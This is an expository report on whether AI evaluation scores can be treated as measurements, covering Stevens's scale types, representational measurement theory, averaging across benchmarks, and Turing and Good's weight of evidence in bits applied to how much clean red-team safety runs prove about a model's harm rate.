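# Whether AI Evaluation Scores Can Be Placed on a Common Scale of Evidence

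## Scale types and the two things an evaluation can measure

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI system, usually a language model. It consists of items such as exam questions, programming tasks, or harmful requests that the model should refuse. The result, called the evaluation score, is nearly always a number, such as the share of questions answered correctly or the share of harmful requests the model complied with. Developers, researchers and regulators do arithmetic with these scores. They average scores from several tests to rank models, subtract last year's score from this year's, and accumulate safety results to support a decision to release a model.

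The kind of scale the numbers are on determines whether such arithmetic is informative about the systems themselves. Philosophers, statisticians and mathematical psychologists have studied this question, in the field of measurement theory, since long before language models existed.

### Amount of a property and amount of evidence

*Validity*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on AI measurement, gives the example of a model that answered 430 of 500 questions correctly. Hardly anyone cares about those particular questions. People read the 86% as a measure of an attribute they cannot observe directly, such as reasoning or coding ability. That attribute is the property measured, and one use of a score is to state how much of it the model has.

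The other use of a score is to support a claim. For example, a developer might cite one as evidence that a model is safe enough to release. The relevant quantity is then how strongly the result favours that claim over a rival one, which is different from how safe the model is.

Two evaluations can produce the same score but provide very different evidence. Suppose testers send a model 100 harmful requests and it complies with none, for a measured harm rate of 0%. They want to know whether the true rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. If requests behave like independent draws, a model with the higher rate would comply with none of the 100 about 90% of the time, and a model with the lower rate about 95% of the time, so the result barely helps. If the testers instead send 10,000 requests and the model again complies with none, the score is still 0%. But a model with the higher rate would do this in about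 one in 22,000 such tests, and a model with the lower rate in about one in 150. The result is now roughly 150 times as probable if the true rate is 0.05% as it is if the true rate is 0.1%. Statisticians call this quotient the likelihood ratio.

Conversely, scores of 60% and 90% on a long multiple-choice test with four options per question differ greatly in amount, but either is enough to show that the model does better than guessing.

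An evaluation can measure how much of a property a model has, or how much evidence a result provides for one claim over another. The amount of evidence depends on both the result and the hypothesis pair, the two claims that the result is used to decide between. For a property such as coding ability, it is unclear whether a rise from 20% to 30% is the same gain as a rise from 80% to 90%, or whether a score of zero means no ability at all. For evidence, it is unclear whether support from a coding test has the same unit as support from an attempt to provoke harmful behaviour, and whether adding the two is valid.

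### Stevens's scale types

The standard vocabulary for scale types comes from a dispute over measuring loudness. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation could be measured. Its members debated for seven years without reaching agreement. Their final report used the sone scale, which assigns numbers to how loud a tone seems to a listener, as a test case. One member held that a numerical law about sensation is meaningless until someone defines what it means to add one sensation to another.

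The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, a co-author of the sone scale, thought the committee had really been arguing about the word "measurement". *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) proposed calling any assignment of numbers by rule a measurement, and then asking which kind it is. His test was to change the numbers and see whether the scale still serves its purpose. The more kinds of change a scale tolerates, the less information its numbers carry.

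| Scale | Permitted change of the numbers | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any change that preserves order | which of two things has more | hardness of minerals |
| Interval | multiply by a positive constant, add any constant | which differences are equal, and the ratio of two differences | Celsius and Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | multiply by a positive constant | the ratio of two values | length, weight, absolute temperature |

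Below these three Stevens put the nominal scale, on which numbers are mere labels, like those on football shirts.

An ordinal scale, such as mineral hardness, records only order. Geologists give one mineral a higher number than another if it can scratch the other. Replacing the numbers 1 to 10 with their squares would preserve every fact about scratching, so the sizes of the gaps between the numbers are arbitrary. On the Celsius scale, equal differences stand for equal expansions of the fluid in the thermometer. Squaring the readings would destroy that property, but converting them to Fahrenheit preserves it. The conversion also moves the zero, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the same two temperatures are 68°F and 50°F. Length has a true zero and only its unit is arbitrary, so a plank twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres.

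This gives a practical check on any claim to have a ratio scale. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), which uses language models as reference machines to set the difficulty of test items, applies this check to AI. If its ability measure is a ratio scale, the abilities measured with two different reference machines should be proportional, as temperatures in kelvin and rankine are. If they were related by a line with an offset, as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit are, the zero would be arbitrary.

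Stevens tied statistics to scale types by the same reasoning. The case at the median of a group stays at the median under any order-preserving change of scale, but the case at the mean is sure to stay at the mean only if the change is linear. Strictly, then, nobody should take means of ordinal numbers. Stevens conceded that the practice often leads to fruitful results and did not want to outlaw it, but he warned that such means are wrong to the extent that the steps of the scale are unequal. Wright (1997) points out in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* that Stevens's later table of scales lists raw test scores as ordinal, next to mineral hardness, and puts a question mark after "standard scores" in the interval row.

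### Where a scale type comes from

Stevens later wrote that any consistent rule for assigning numbers would do, which seems to let an investigator choose the scale type. Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, describe how a school of mathematical psychologists broke with him on this point. In the representational theory, which Luce and Suppes set out with David Krantz and Amos Tversky in *Foundations of Measurement* from 1971 onwards, a scale type has to follow from relations that people can observe among the things measured.

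Weight is the model case. With a pan balance one can observe two things: which of two objects is heavier, and what happens when two objects share a pan. A measure of weight is a function *f* that gives every object a positive number and mirrors both observations:

- *f*(*a*) ≥ *f*(*b*) exactly when *a* is at least as heavy as *b*;
- *f*(*a* and *b* together) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*).

The first problem, existence, is whether the observations obey laws that allow such a function. (If *a* outweighed *b*, *b* outweighed *c* and *c* outweighed *a*, no numbers could fit.) The other problem, uniqueness, is how many functions fit. If an object *a* balances *n* copies of a standard weight *u*, the second condition forces *f*(*a*) = *n* × *f*(*u*) for every acceptable function *f*. Two acceptable functions can therefore differ only in the number they give to *u*, which is the unit. Weight is on a ratio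 scale because balances behave this way. Without the second observation, only "heavier than" is left, and any order-preserving change of *f* fits equally well, so the scale is ordinal.

Sensations and abilities have no obvious counterpart to putting two objects in one pan of a balance, and the physicist Norman Campbell concluded that psychologists could not measure at all. Representational theorists answered that joining objects is only one of several ways to establish a measurement scale. Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed in 1964 that order alone can be enough when two factors jointly produce an effect, as intensity and frequency jointly determine how loud a tone sounds. If the ordering of the combinations obeys certain laws, which can be tested against data, one can assign numbers to the levels of each factor so that their sums reproduce the ordering, and those numbers form an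 interval scale. One of the laws is that if one intensity sounds louder than another at some frequency, it does so at every frequency.

In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) proposes building AI measurement on this theory and gives the example relation "is at least as capable as" among AI systems. By itself, that relation only orders the systems, so it supports only an ordinal scale. A stronger scale needs a further observable relation, such as a lawful pattern of which models succeed on which tasks.

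The theory also defines precisely what makes a numerical statement meaningless. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, call a statement meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permitted transformation of the numbers in it. If yesterday's maximum was 100°F and today's is 110°F, the ratio is 1.10. In Celsius, the same temperatures are 37.8 and 43.3, and the ratio is 1.15. The statement "today was 1.10 times as hot as yesterday" is therefore meaningless, because it is true in Fahrenheit and false in Celsius. Comparing averages is meaningful, because changing every temperature *x* to *kx* + *l* changes every average in the same way. If January was warmer on average than February in one unit, it was also warmer in the other. But the sum of two days' temperatures may exceed a third day's in Fahrenheit and fall short of it in Celsius. Suppes and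 Zinnes conclude that a list of allowed operations can't determine which statements are meaningful, since both kinds of statement can use addition.

### Two models and two averages

The table applies this to two imaginary AI models on two tests. The first three columns of numbers are ordinary scores. The last three are log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the share solved to the share not solved.

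| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Mean score | Log-odds, test 1 | Log-odds, test 2 | Mean log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.35 | −2.20 | 0.41 | −0.90 |
| Model B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.85 | −0.85 | −0.85 |

A has the higher mean score, and B has the higher mean log-odds. Converting scores to log-odds preserves their order within each test, since a higher share solved always has higher log-odds, but it changes the size of the gaps between them. In plain scores, B leads by 0.20 on test 1 and A leads by 0.30 on test 2. In log-odds, B's lead is 1.35 and A's is 1.25, because the logarithm stretches differences near zero. Latent trait models, which estimate an unobserved ability from test results, usually use log-odds.

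If the scores are ordinal measures of ability, then, "A is better on average" is meaningless in the sense of Suppes and Zinnes. Some comparisons of averages hold under every order-preserving change, and *On Measurement Scales* (2022), a paper in the philosophy of science, gives the condition. At every level of the scale, the share of members at or below that level must be no larger in the group with the higher average than in the other group, and at some level it must be smaller. A and B don't meet this condition, because half of A's scores and none of B's lie below 0.20, while half of A's and all of B's lie below 0.40. If A had scored 0.35 and 0.60, no order-preserving change could have given B the higher average.

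Even with equal intervals within each test, the two tests would still need a common unit. Stretching the scale of test 1 by any factor above 1.5 makes B's lead there outweigh A's lead on test 2. An evaluator can do this without noticing, by splitting test 1 into two halves of similar difficulty and reporting them as separate tests. A then averages 0.27 over the three tests, and B averages 0.30. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which fits one statistical model to average scores from many benchmarks (standard public tests), notes that its own method has the same weakness, because arbitrarily splitting one benchmark in effect doubles its weight.

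According to *Beyond Arrow* (2026), a study of how to combine several criteria into one ranking, the prevailing practice is to rank systems by the arithmetic mean of their scores across tasks, which is weakest when a suite includes ordinal criteria such as interpretability ratings. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) criticizes leaderboards for routinely treating judges' ratings on scales such as 1 to 10 as interval data. This can reverse the estimated effects, and collecting more ratings does not correct the error.

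### Why a percentage is a ratio scale of the wrong thing

The percentage of tasks solved is as valid a measurement as any in science. It has a true zero, no tasks solved, and a model that solved 40 tasks solved twice as many as one that solved 20. Stevens called the scale of counting the foremost of the ratio scales. Suppes and Zinnes class counting as an absolute scale, because even its unit is fixed; converting a count to a percentage only rescales it. If a customer's workload consisted of tasks drawn equally from tests 1 and 2 above, and only the number of solved tasks mattered, model A would be the better purchase and log-odds would be irrelevant.

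Treating the number of tasks solved as an amount of ability causes problems. Wright compares right answers to apples, whose number gives at most an order of amounts if they vary in size. If model X solves 20 questions on a 100-question test and model Y solves those 20 and 20 more, Y's score is twice X's. Replacing 50 of the questions that neither could solve with easy ones that both can solve changes the scores to 70 for X and 90 for Y, so Y's score is only 29% higher. If only Y could solve the new questions, the scores would be 20 and 90. The models are the same in all three cases, but only their order stays constant, and even that depends on Y solving everything X solves.

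A score of zero also need not mean a complete lack of ability. On a test of research mathematics, a model that can do school algebra and a model that cannot count may both score zero, because the zero point depends on the test. Luce and Suppes leave ability and achievement testing out of their survey for this sort of reason. Testers count correct items and then fit the counts to a normal distribution, but they state no laws connecting the counts to an attribute.

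A score can also fail to track the property at all, and changing the scale won't fix that. *Validity* describes a coding benchmark whose items come from a popular tutorial site. Its rankings are stable from run to run, but the top models are the ones that were trained on the site, and the scores reflect memory for particular solutions. Estimating these scores more precisely would not make them a better measure of coding ability.

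### How strict the scale types are

Not everyone accepts these categories as rules for handling data. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who apply Stevens's terms ignore both the early criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. *On Measurement Scales* objects more specifically that most real scales fall between "ordinal" and "interval". A researcher may know that a scale's steps are unequal but that none is three times as large as another. That knowledge rules out many transformations that the ordinal label would permit.

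The example of the two models supports the objection. For B to come out ahead, a point of score between 0.10 and 0.30 must on average be worth more than 1.5 times a point between 0.30 and 0.60. On the log-odds scale, it is worth about 1.6 times as much. Anyone with grounds to think this ratio is below 1.5 could rank A first without an interval scale. Rizza (2025) replies to this and other recent critics that they have separated measurement theory from the scientific work that gives it its purpose. That may be fair as philosophy, but it does not affect the arithmetic. In many cases, partial knowledge of the relative sizes of the steps between scores is probably the most that AI evaluators can hope for.

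*On Measurement Scales* also connects the two things a score can measure. Suppose the hypothesis is that group A has more of some property on average than group B, and the evidence is that A's computed average is higher. If the steps of the scale are equal, the evidence proves the hypothesis. The more unequal the steps may be, the less the evidence supports the hypothesis, until at the extreme it gives no support. Doubt about a property's scale therefore weakens the evidence for claims about that property, but it does not imply that the evidence itself has no good scale.

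### Standards, calibration and ground truth

Temperature illustrates three more terms used in this report. A reference standard is a system, a set of items or a group of raters whose value people fix by agreement so that they can compare other results with it. The Celsius scale used melting ice and boiling water, set at 0 and 100 degrees. Calibration means adjusting an instrument until its readings match the standards, then working out what values the readings between them represent. The second step is harder. *Measurement in Science*, the survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts Ernst Mach's observation that thermometer fluids do not expand in proportion to one another, so two thermometers that agree at both fixed points can disagree halfway. Ground truth is knowledge of the correct answer that comes from outside the instrument being tested. For a thermometer in a bath,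 it is knowledge of the bath's real temperature obtained by some other means.

### Five views

Two of the main views concern the scale of evidence, and three concern the scale of the property measured.

1. Evaluators can count evidence in bits, because the logarithm of the likelihood ratio gives results from any test a common unit.
2. Evidence needs an absolute scale, as temperature did, and until somebody builds one, equal numbers may stand for unequal support in different problems.
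3. Latent trait models turn scores into abilities with equal intervals, by estimating how able each system is and how difficult each test is.
4. Time, search cost or money gives a ratio scale, because each already has a true zero and a unit.
5. Scores establish an order among systems and nothing more, so averages and differences go beyond what anyone has observed.

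## The view that evidence can be counted in bits

The idea of giving evidence a unit comes from codebreaking. In 1940 and 1941, Alan Turing and his colleagues at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, had to use many clues, most of them weak, to choose between rival hypotheses about German ciphers. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, recalls that they scored the clues in a unit Turing had named and entered the scores on tens of thousands of sheets from the town of Banbury. I. J. Good, who was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, used the idea for the rest of his career and expected it to also improve the judgements of doctors and lawyers.

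### Odds, factors and logarithms

The scores rest on Bayes' theorem. Let H₁ and H₀ be two rival claims and E a result. Write P(E | H₁) for the probability of the result if H₁ is true, and P(H₁ | E) for the probability of H₁ in the light of the result. Then

- P(H₁ | E) = P(H₁) × P(E | H₁) / P(E)
- P(H₀ | E) = P(H₀) × P(E | H₀) / P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(E) and leaves a rule about odds, meaning the probability of one claim divided by the probability of its rival:

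posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the result, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

The last term is the weight of evidence. Suppose that once we know whether H₁ or H₀ is true, learning one of two results doesn't change the probability of the other. The probability of getting both results under either hypothesis is then the product of their separate probabilities under that hypothesis, so the two likelihood ratios multiply and the two weights add.

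Turing's *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper that appeared in typeset form in 2015, works through an example with invented statistics, in which one man in five dies of heart failure. A man has died, and three facts about him are relevant to the cause.

| Fact | Probability if heart failure | Probability if another cause | Likelihood ratio | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
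| He died in bed | 2/3 | 1/4 | 2.67 | 1.4 |
| His father died of heart failure | 2/5 | 1/6 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| His bedroom was on the ground floor | 1/2 | 1/20 | 10 | 3.3 |
| All three | | | 64 | 6.0 |

The prior odds of heart failure are 1 to 4, which is −2 bits. Adding 6 bits gives +4 bits, or odds of 16 to 1 in favour. Turing's condition for adding is that, among men who died of heart failure, knowing that a man slept on the ground floor must not make it any more likely that he died in bed, and the same must hold among the other men. If the condition fails, *The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence* (Good, 2003) gives a more general rule, in which the weight of two results is the weight of the first plus the weight of the second given the first. Counting the same result a second time adds nothing, because once the result is known, its probability is 1 under both hypotheses.

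Turing measured evidence in base-10 logarithms. He called the unit a ban and usually worked in tenths of a ban, or decibans. One bit is 3.01 decibans, so the heart-failure evidence comes to 18.1 decibans. According to Good, a deciban or half a deciban is about the smallest change in evidence people can perceive intuitively.

The codebreakers used the unit on a large scale. To test a possible key for one column of a cipher, Turing decoded the column with that key, looked up a score for each resulting letter in a table based on letter frequencies in English, and added the scores. In his worked example, the key B produces a Q, which lowers its score by 26 half-decibans, and three S's, which raise it by 17. The column totals −17, so the odds on that key fall by a factor of about seven. He noted that treating the letters as independent was "not quite correct" but a useful approximation.

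People used likelihood ratios as measures of evidence before Turing. *Did Alan Turing Invent the Bayes factor?* traces this use to Johann Lambert in 1760 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1777, and the phrase "weight of evidence" to the philosopher C. S. Peirce in 1878.

### Zero, sign and unit

For a fixed pair of hypotheses, the weight of evidence meets the requirements of a ratio scale. It is zero when the result is equally probable under both hypotheses, because such a result leaves the odds unchanged, though advocates of an absolute scale dispute this choice of zero. Exchanging the two hypotheses reverses the sign but not the size, so the scale is signed, like electric charge. Changing the base of the logarithm multiplies every weight by the same positive constant, which is the only kind of change a ratio scale permits.

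In the representational theory, combining two conditionally independent results corresponds to putting two objects in the same pan of a balance when measuring weight. The likelihood ratios of such results multiply, so an increasing function *g* of the likelihood ratio is additive only if *g*(*xy*) = *g*(*x*) + *g*(*y*) for all positive ratios *x* and *y*. The only increasing functions that satisfy this equation are positive multiples of the logarithm.

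Drawing balls from an urn illustrates the unit. One hypothesis is that all the balls are white, and the other is that half are. Each white ball, drawn and then put back, provides one bit of evidence for "all white". Ten in a row provide ten bits, which multiply the odds of "all white" by 1,024.

Turing noticed that the likelihood ratio in favour of a false hypothesis averages exactly 1. Good illustrates this in *Weight of Evidence* with a die that may be loaded to show a six one time in three. A six doubles the odds that the die is loaded, and any other number multiplies them by 4/5. If the die is fair, the average factor is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1. A positive quantity that averages 1 can reach 1,024, which is ten bits, at most once in 1,024 times. So if the probabilities in the ratio are right, any test, whether of dice, ciphers or language models, will produce ten bits or more for the wrong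 one of two hypotheses at most that often.

Misleading results below that limit are common. When the total evidence is the sum of many small independent pieces, its standard deviation in decibans is about three times the square root of its mean. In Good's example, a study expected to yield 16 decibans (5.3 bits) for the true hypothesis has a one in six chance of yielding less than 4 decibans, and a one in 740 chance of multiplying the odds on the false hypothesis by more than 100.

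The words "for a fixed hypothesis pair" matter because the same evidence can be worth a different number of bits when the rival hypothesis changes. Turing imagines three messages in a new cipher, each with V in the 17th place and G in the 18th. If the letters were random, each message would have VG there with probability 1/676, so the three together are worth 28 bits for the rule "always VG" over "random". Turing guesses that the prior probability of such a rule is one in five million, or −22 bits, which leaves odds of about 60 to 1 in favour. He then calls the argument partly fallacious, because it allows for only two possibilities. The cipher might instead use one of four letter pairs in those places, and VG might have come up three times by chance. If the four pairs are equally likely, the same messages are worth only 6 bits for "always VG" over this third hypothesis.

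Both weights are correct, so a number of bits is incomplete without its hypothesis pair.

### The weight of a clean safety test

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to red-teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. In the simplest case, testers send *n* prompts and see no harmful output. If each prompt independently produces harm with probability *p*, a clean run has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The weight of a clean run in favour of an acceptable rate *p*₀ over an elevated rate *p*₁ is therefore

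*n* × log₂[(1 − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₁)]

For small rates, this is close to 1.44 × *n*(*p*₁ − *p*₀), or 1.44 bits times the difference between the two expected numbers of harmful outputs. Kaur sets *n* at 520, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful prompts, and sets the acceptable rate at half the elevated rate. The table gives the weight of a clean run and of a run with exactly one harmful output.

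| Elevated against acceptable rate | No harmful output in 520 | One harmful output in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% against 0.5% | 3.78 bits for the lower rate | 2.77 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.5% against 0.25% | 1.88 bits for the lower rate | 0.88 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.1% against 0.05% | 0.375 bits for the lower rate | 0.625 bits for the higher rate |
| 0.01% against 0.005% | 0.038 bits for the lower rate | 0.963 bits for the higher rate |

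In the top row a clean run multiplies the odds on the acceptable rate by nearly 14, and in the bottom row by 1.03.

In the last column, a run with one harmful output can count in a model's favour. Testers should expect about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts at a 1% rate and between two and three at 0.5%, so a single one fits the lower rate better. The harmful output is twice as probable under the higher rate, which is one bit for that rate, but the 519 clean responses count against it. If a clean run would be worth *w* bits for the lower rate, a run with one harmful output is worth about 1 − *w* bits for the higher rate. The two runs are equally strong evidence when *w* is one half, which for 520 prompts happens at an elevated rate of 0.133%. Kaur calls this the crossing rate. It is proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of prompts, so with 100,000 prompts it is about 0.0007%.

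Kaur concludes that above the crossing rate, a clean run is stronger evidence than a single failure. This is true of the size of the evidence, but a clean run outweighs a failure that points the other way only between 0.133% and 0.267%. Above 0.267%, both results favour the lower rate, so the clean run has no opposing evidence to outweigh.

The number of bits needed depends on the decision. Let *L* be the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from delaying a safe one, and let *O* be the prior odds that the risk is elevated. Releasing has the lower expected loss once the posterior odds of elevated risk fall to 1/*L*. A clean run must therefore multiply the prior odds by τ = 1/(*L* × *O*) or less, so it must supply at least log₂ *L* + log₂ *O* bits. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one needs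 6.6 bits. That takes 915 clean prompts if the elevated rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. A regulator with the same *L* who starts at 10 to 1 against elevated risk needs half as many bits and prompts.

Kaur's two theorems follow from the formula for a clean run. Suppose testers can run at most *N* roughly independent trials, and let *r* be the acceptable rate divided by the elevated one. If the elevated rate is above about −ln τ / (*N*(1 − *r*)), a clean run within that limit can reach the threshold, but if it is lower, no such run can, however varied the prompts are. With 100,000 trials, a threshold of one bit and *r* at one half, this boundary is about one harmful output in 72,000 prompts.

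Kaur does not claim that the mathematics is new. The second theorem is less absolute than the word "impossibility" suggests, since running a hundred times as many independent prompts would lower the boundary a hundredfold. A more sensitive test for harm can also lower it by changing what testers record, but rescoring the recorded outcomes can't, because processing data never adds evidence about its source.

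Most of the inputs are assumptions. Kaur audits eight evaluation suites, the largest with 2,100 items, but the only number specific to each suite is its size. Kaur uses the same harm rates for all eight and describes them as defensible rather than authoritative. Halving the rate and capping the trials at 100,000 are also choices. Reasonable changes to these inputs would alter the second decimal place of a weight, but not the conclusion that such suites are adequate at 1% and far too small at 0.01%.

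Two further assumptions, that responses are independent and that test prompts resemble those in actual use, tend to make the weights too large. Test authors often write prompts as variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation tends to refuse the rest. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between responses to them, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones, and the 3.78 bits shrink to about 1.1. The weights also apply only to the harm rate on prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Without an assumption linking the test to actual use, no limit on the harm rate in use can be inferred from a clean run of any length.

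Developers rarely publish the information needed to compute a weight. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. That result, in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, was that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, so readers cannot calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate users would encounter.

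### Attack success and discrimination

The formula does not require a fixed list of prompts, so a trial can be a whole campaign in which an expert adapts each attempt to the last. Let *q*₁ be the probability that the campaign produces harm if the model is unsafe, and *q*₀ the probability that it does so if the model is acceptable. A campaign that produces no harm then provides log₂[(1 − *q*₀) / (1 − *q*₁)] bits of evidence that the model is acceptable.

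Suppose *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.1. One failed campaign is then nine times as probable with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much, assuming rates of 0.05% for an acceptable model and 0.1% for an unsafe one. If *q*₀ rises to 0.6, a failed campaign provides only 0.58 bits, and five provide 2.92, still less than the single campaign in the first case. If both probabilities are 0.9, failed campaigns provide no evidence, however many there are.

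The attack success rate on unsafe models is 90% in all three cases, so a reader can't tell from that rate alone how much evidence a failed attack provides. The same is true of a successful attack, which provides 3.17 bits of evidence for "unsafe" with the first pair of probabilities but 0.08 bits with the second, because an attack that works on nearly every model reveals little about any one of them.

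Kaur chose these probabilities to illustrate the structure, and they do not describe any real attack. Estimating *q*₁ requires a model known to be unsafe, and estimating *q*₀ is harder because it requires models known to be acceptable. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each depending on the last, has run one trial, and counting them as a hundred trials would greatly inflate the evidence.

Kaur is cautious about comparing weights of evidence across hypothesis pairs. For example, one question is whether a model's harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, and another is whether the model can produce a certain harmful output at all. A reproduced example of the output is very strong evidence that the model can produce it. Dividing the example's weight by the 0.375 bits from a clean run on the rate question makes the example look about eighteen times as strong as the run. Kaur calls this comparison invalid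 because the two weights measure evidence on different questions, and leaves open how to combine different types of evidence. Vieland (2016), in *Measurement of Statistical Evidence*, raises a related doubt, which goes back to the philosopher Ian Hacking, about whether equal likelihood ratios mean equal support in different applications.

A defender of bits can correctly reply that one bit of evidence always doubles the odds between the two hypotheses being compared, but this does not provide a common scale for claims such as "this model is safe". To add the two weights, an evaluator would first have to state one pair of hypotheses that both results bear on.

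### Rival measures of support

Even for a single pair, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is one of several measures that philosophers have proposed for how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. The simplest alternatives subtract the hypothesis's old probability from its new one, or divide the new one by the old. These measures differ in which evidence they rank as stronger.

| Change in probability | Difference | Ratio of probabilities | Likelihood ratio | Bits |
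|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 9 points | 10 | 11 | 3.5 |
| 50% to 80% | 30 points | 1.6 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 50% to 99% | 49 points | 1.98 | 99 | 6.6 |

The evidence in the top row is the weakest of the three when measured by the difference between probabilities, the strongest when measured by their ratio, and the second strongest when measured in bits. Fitelson (1999) points out in *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation and the Problem of Measure Sensitivity* that many arguments about confirmation depend on an unstated choice of measure.

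Good argues for the logarithm from two requirements. The weight of evidence for guilt should depend only on the probability of the evidence given guilt and its probability given innocence. The final probability of guilt should depend only on that weight and the initial probability. He deduces from these requirements that the weight must be a function of the likelihood ratio. If weights must also add, that function must be the logarithm, up to the choice of unit.

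Additivity alone would not have been enough, because differences in probability also add, as Good acknowledges. A rise from 50% to 80% followed by one from 80% to 94% is a rise from 50% to 94%. Suppose two independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, produced those two steps. Measured by difference, the first is worth 30 points and the second 14, although they are equally diagnostic, and these values would swap if the results came in the opposite order. In bits, each is worth 2, in either order and from any starting point. Good adds that a rise of 25 points means quite different things from 50%, where it leads to 75%, and from 75%, where it leads to certainty. Such a rise is impossible from 90%.

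The ratio of probabilities can stay the same when an irrelevant claim is added to a hypothesis, although intuitively the evidence should then give less support. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be two-headed or fair, and it lands heads. The ratio is 1.33 both for "the coin has two heads" and for "the coin has two heads and it will rain tomorrow", because each makes heads certain. If rain has a probability of one half, adding it lowers the likelihood ratio, which compares a hypothesis with its negation, from 2 to 1.5. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004) discuss this problem and report that Fitelson had earlier found strong grounds for preferring the likelihood ratio.

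Several measures order all evidence exactly as the likelihood ratio does but are not additive. The philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed one in 1952: the difference between P(E | H₁) and P(E | H₀), divided by their sum. It gives 0.6 to a result with a likelihood ratio of 4, and 0.88 to two such results together. The choice between this measure and the logarithm is therefore a question of scale type in Stevens's sense. Vassend (2014), in *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity*, treats it that way and argues that if a measure of confirmation must be at least an interval scale, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the only good candidate. Someone who thinks support can only be ranked as stronger or weaker can accept this conditional argument without measuring support in bits.

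Other starting assumptions lead to other measures. *Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support* starts from the traditional view that inductive logic extends deductive logic. On that view, it is natural to require that conclusive proof count as maximal support whatever the prior probability. The difference measure does not meet this requirement, since proving a claim that was already 90% probable raises its probability by only 10 percentage points. The likelihood ratio meets it, because proof makes the ratio infinite. But the share of remaining doubt that the evidence removes also meets it, and that measure ranks the table's three rows in the same order as the difference measure.

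The difference measure is also useful for deciding whether to release a model. The expected harm from release is proportional to the probability that the model is unsafe, so a rise of 30 percentage points adds more expected harm than a rise of 9. Good would answer that harm matters to the decision, but that evidence should depend on probabilities alone. His separation is convenient for publishing test results because a developer doesn't know what every reader believed beforehand, and readers who start from 1% and 50% can use the same number of bits.

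People can't use a count of bits without their starting probabilities, as the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in a discussion of Good's survey. For example, two coin tosses might almost always come out different, with a 5% probability of two heads, 5% of two tails, and 90% of one of each. If the first toss lands heads, the probability that both tosses are heads rises from 5% to 10%, while the probability that the second toss is heads falls from 50% to 10%. The two claims are now equivalent, yet the same result is worth +1.1 bits for one and −3.2 bits for the other. Seidenfeld took this to show that weight of evidence is no guide to what to believe. Good replied that the claims were not equivalent before the first toss, and that their final odds agree, at 1 to 9. He thereby answered the charge of inconsistency but conceded the practical point that bits measure a change in the odds, while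 a decision also depends on the odds themselves.

The significance level is a more familiar rival in practice. It is the probability, if a hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Good shows that it works poorly as a unit. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, and the hypothesis is that 50 are black. In 90,000 draws with replacement, black comes up 45,300 times. The significance level is 4.6%, so a conventional test at 5% rejects the hypothesis. But the observed 50.3% is much closer to 50% than to 51%, the nearest alternative the urn allows, and the likelihood ratio favours the rejected hypothesis by about 400 to 1. In a small sample, the same 4.6% could be modest evidence against the hypothesis.

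### Hypotheses that cover many cases

So far each hypothesis has given every possible result a definite probability. Statisticians call such hypotheses simple. The statistician Richard Royall built a theory of evidence from them, without using prior probabilities. Its central principle, the law of likelihood, is that data support one hypothesis over another if they are more probable under the first, and that the likelihood ratio measures how strongly. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt (2014)*, a blog post, objects among other things that Royall generally limits the account to simple hypotheses.

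The limit matters for AI because "this model is unsafe" covers every harm rate above some level, so it is not a simple hypothesis. A clean run has a different probability under each rate. To get a single probability for a clean run from an unsafe model, an evaluator has to average these probabilities, weighting each by how plausible its rate is if the model is unsafe. The ratio of two such averages is called a Bayes factor. Good and Turing knew this averaging rule as the theorem of the weighted average of factors, which Good states in *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*.

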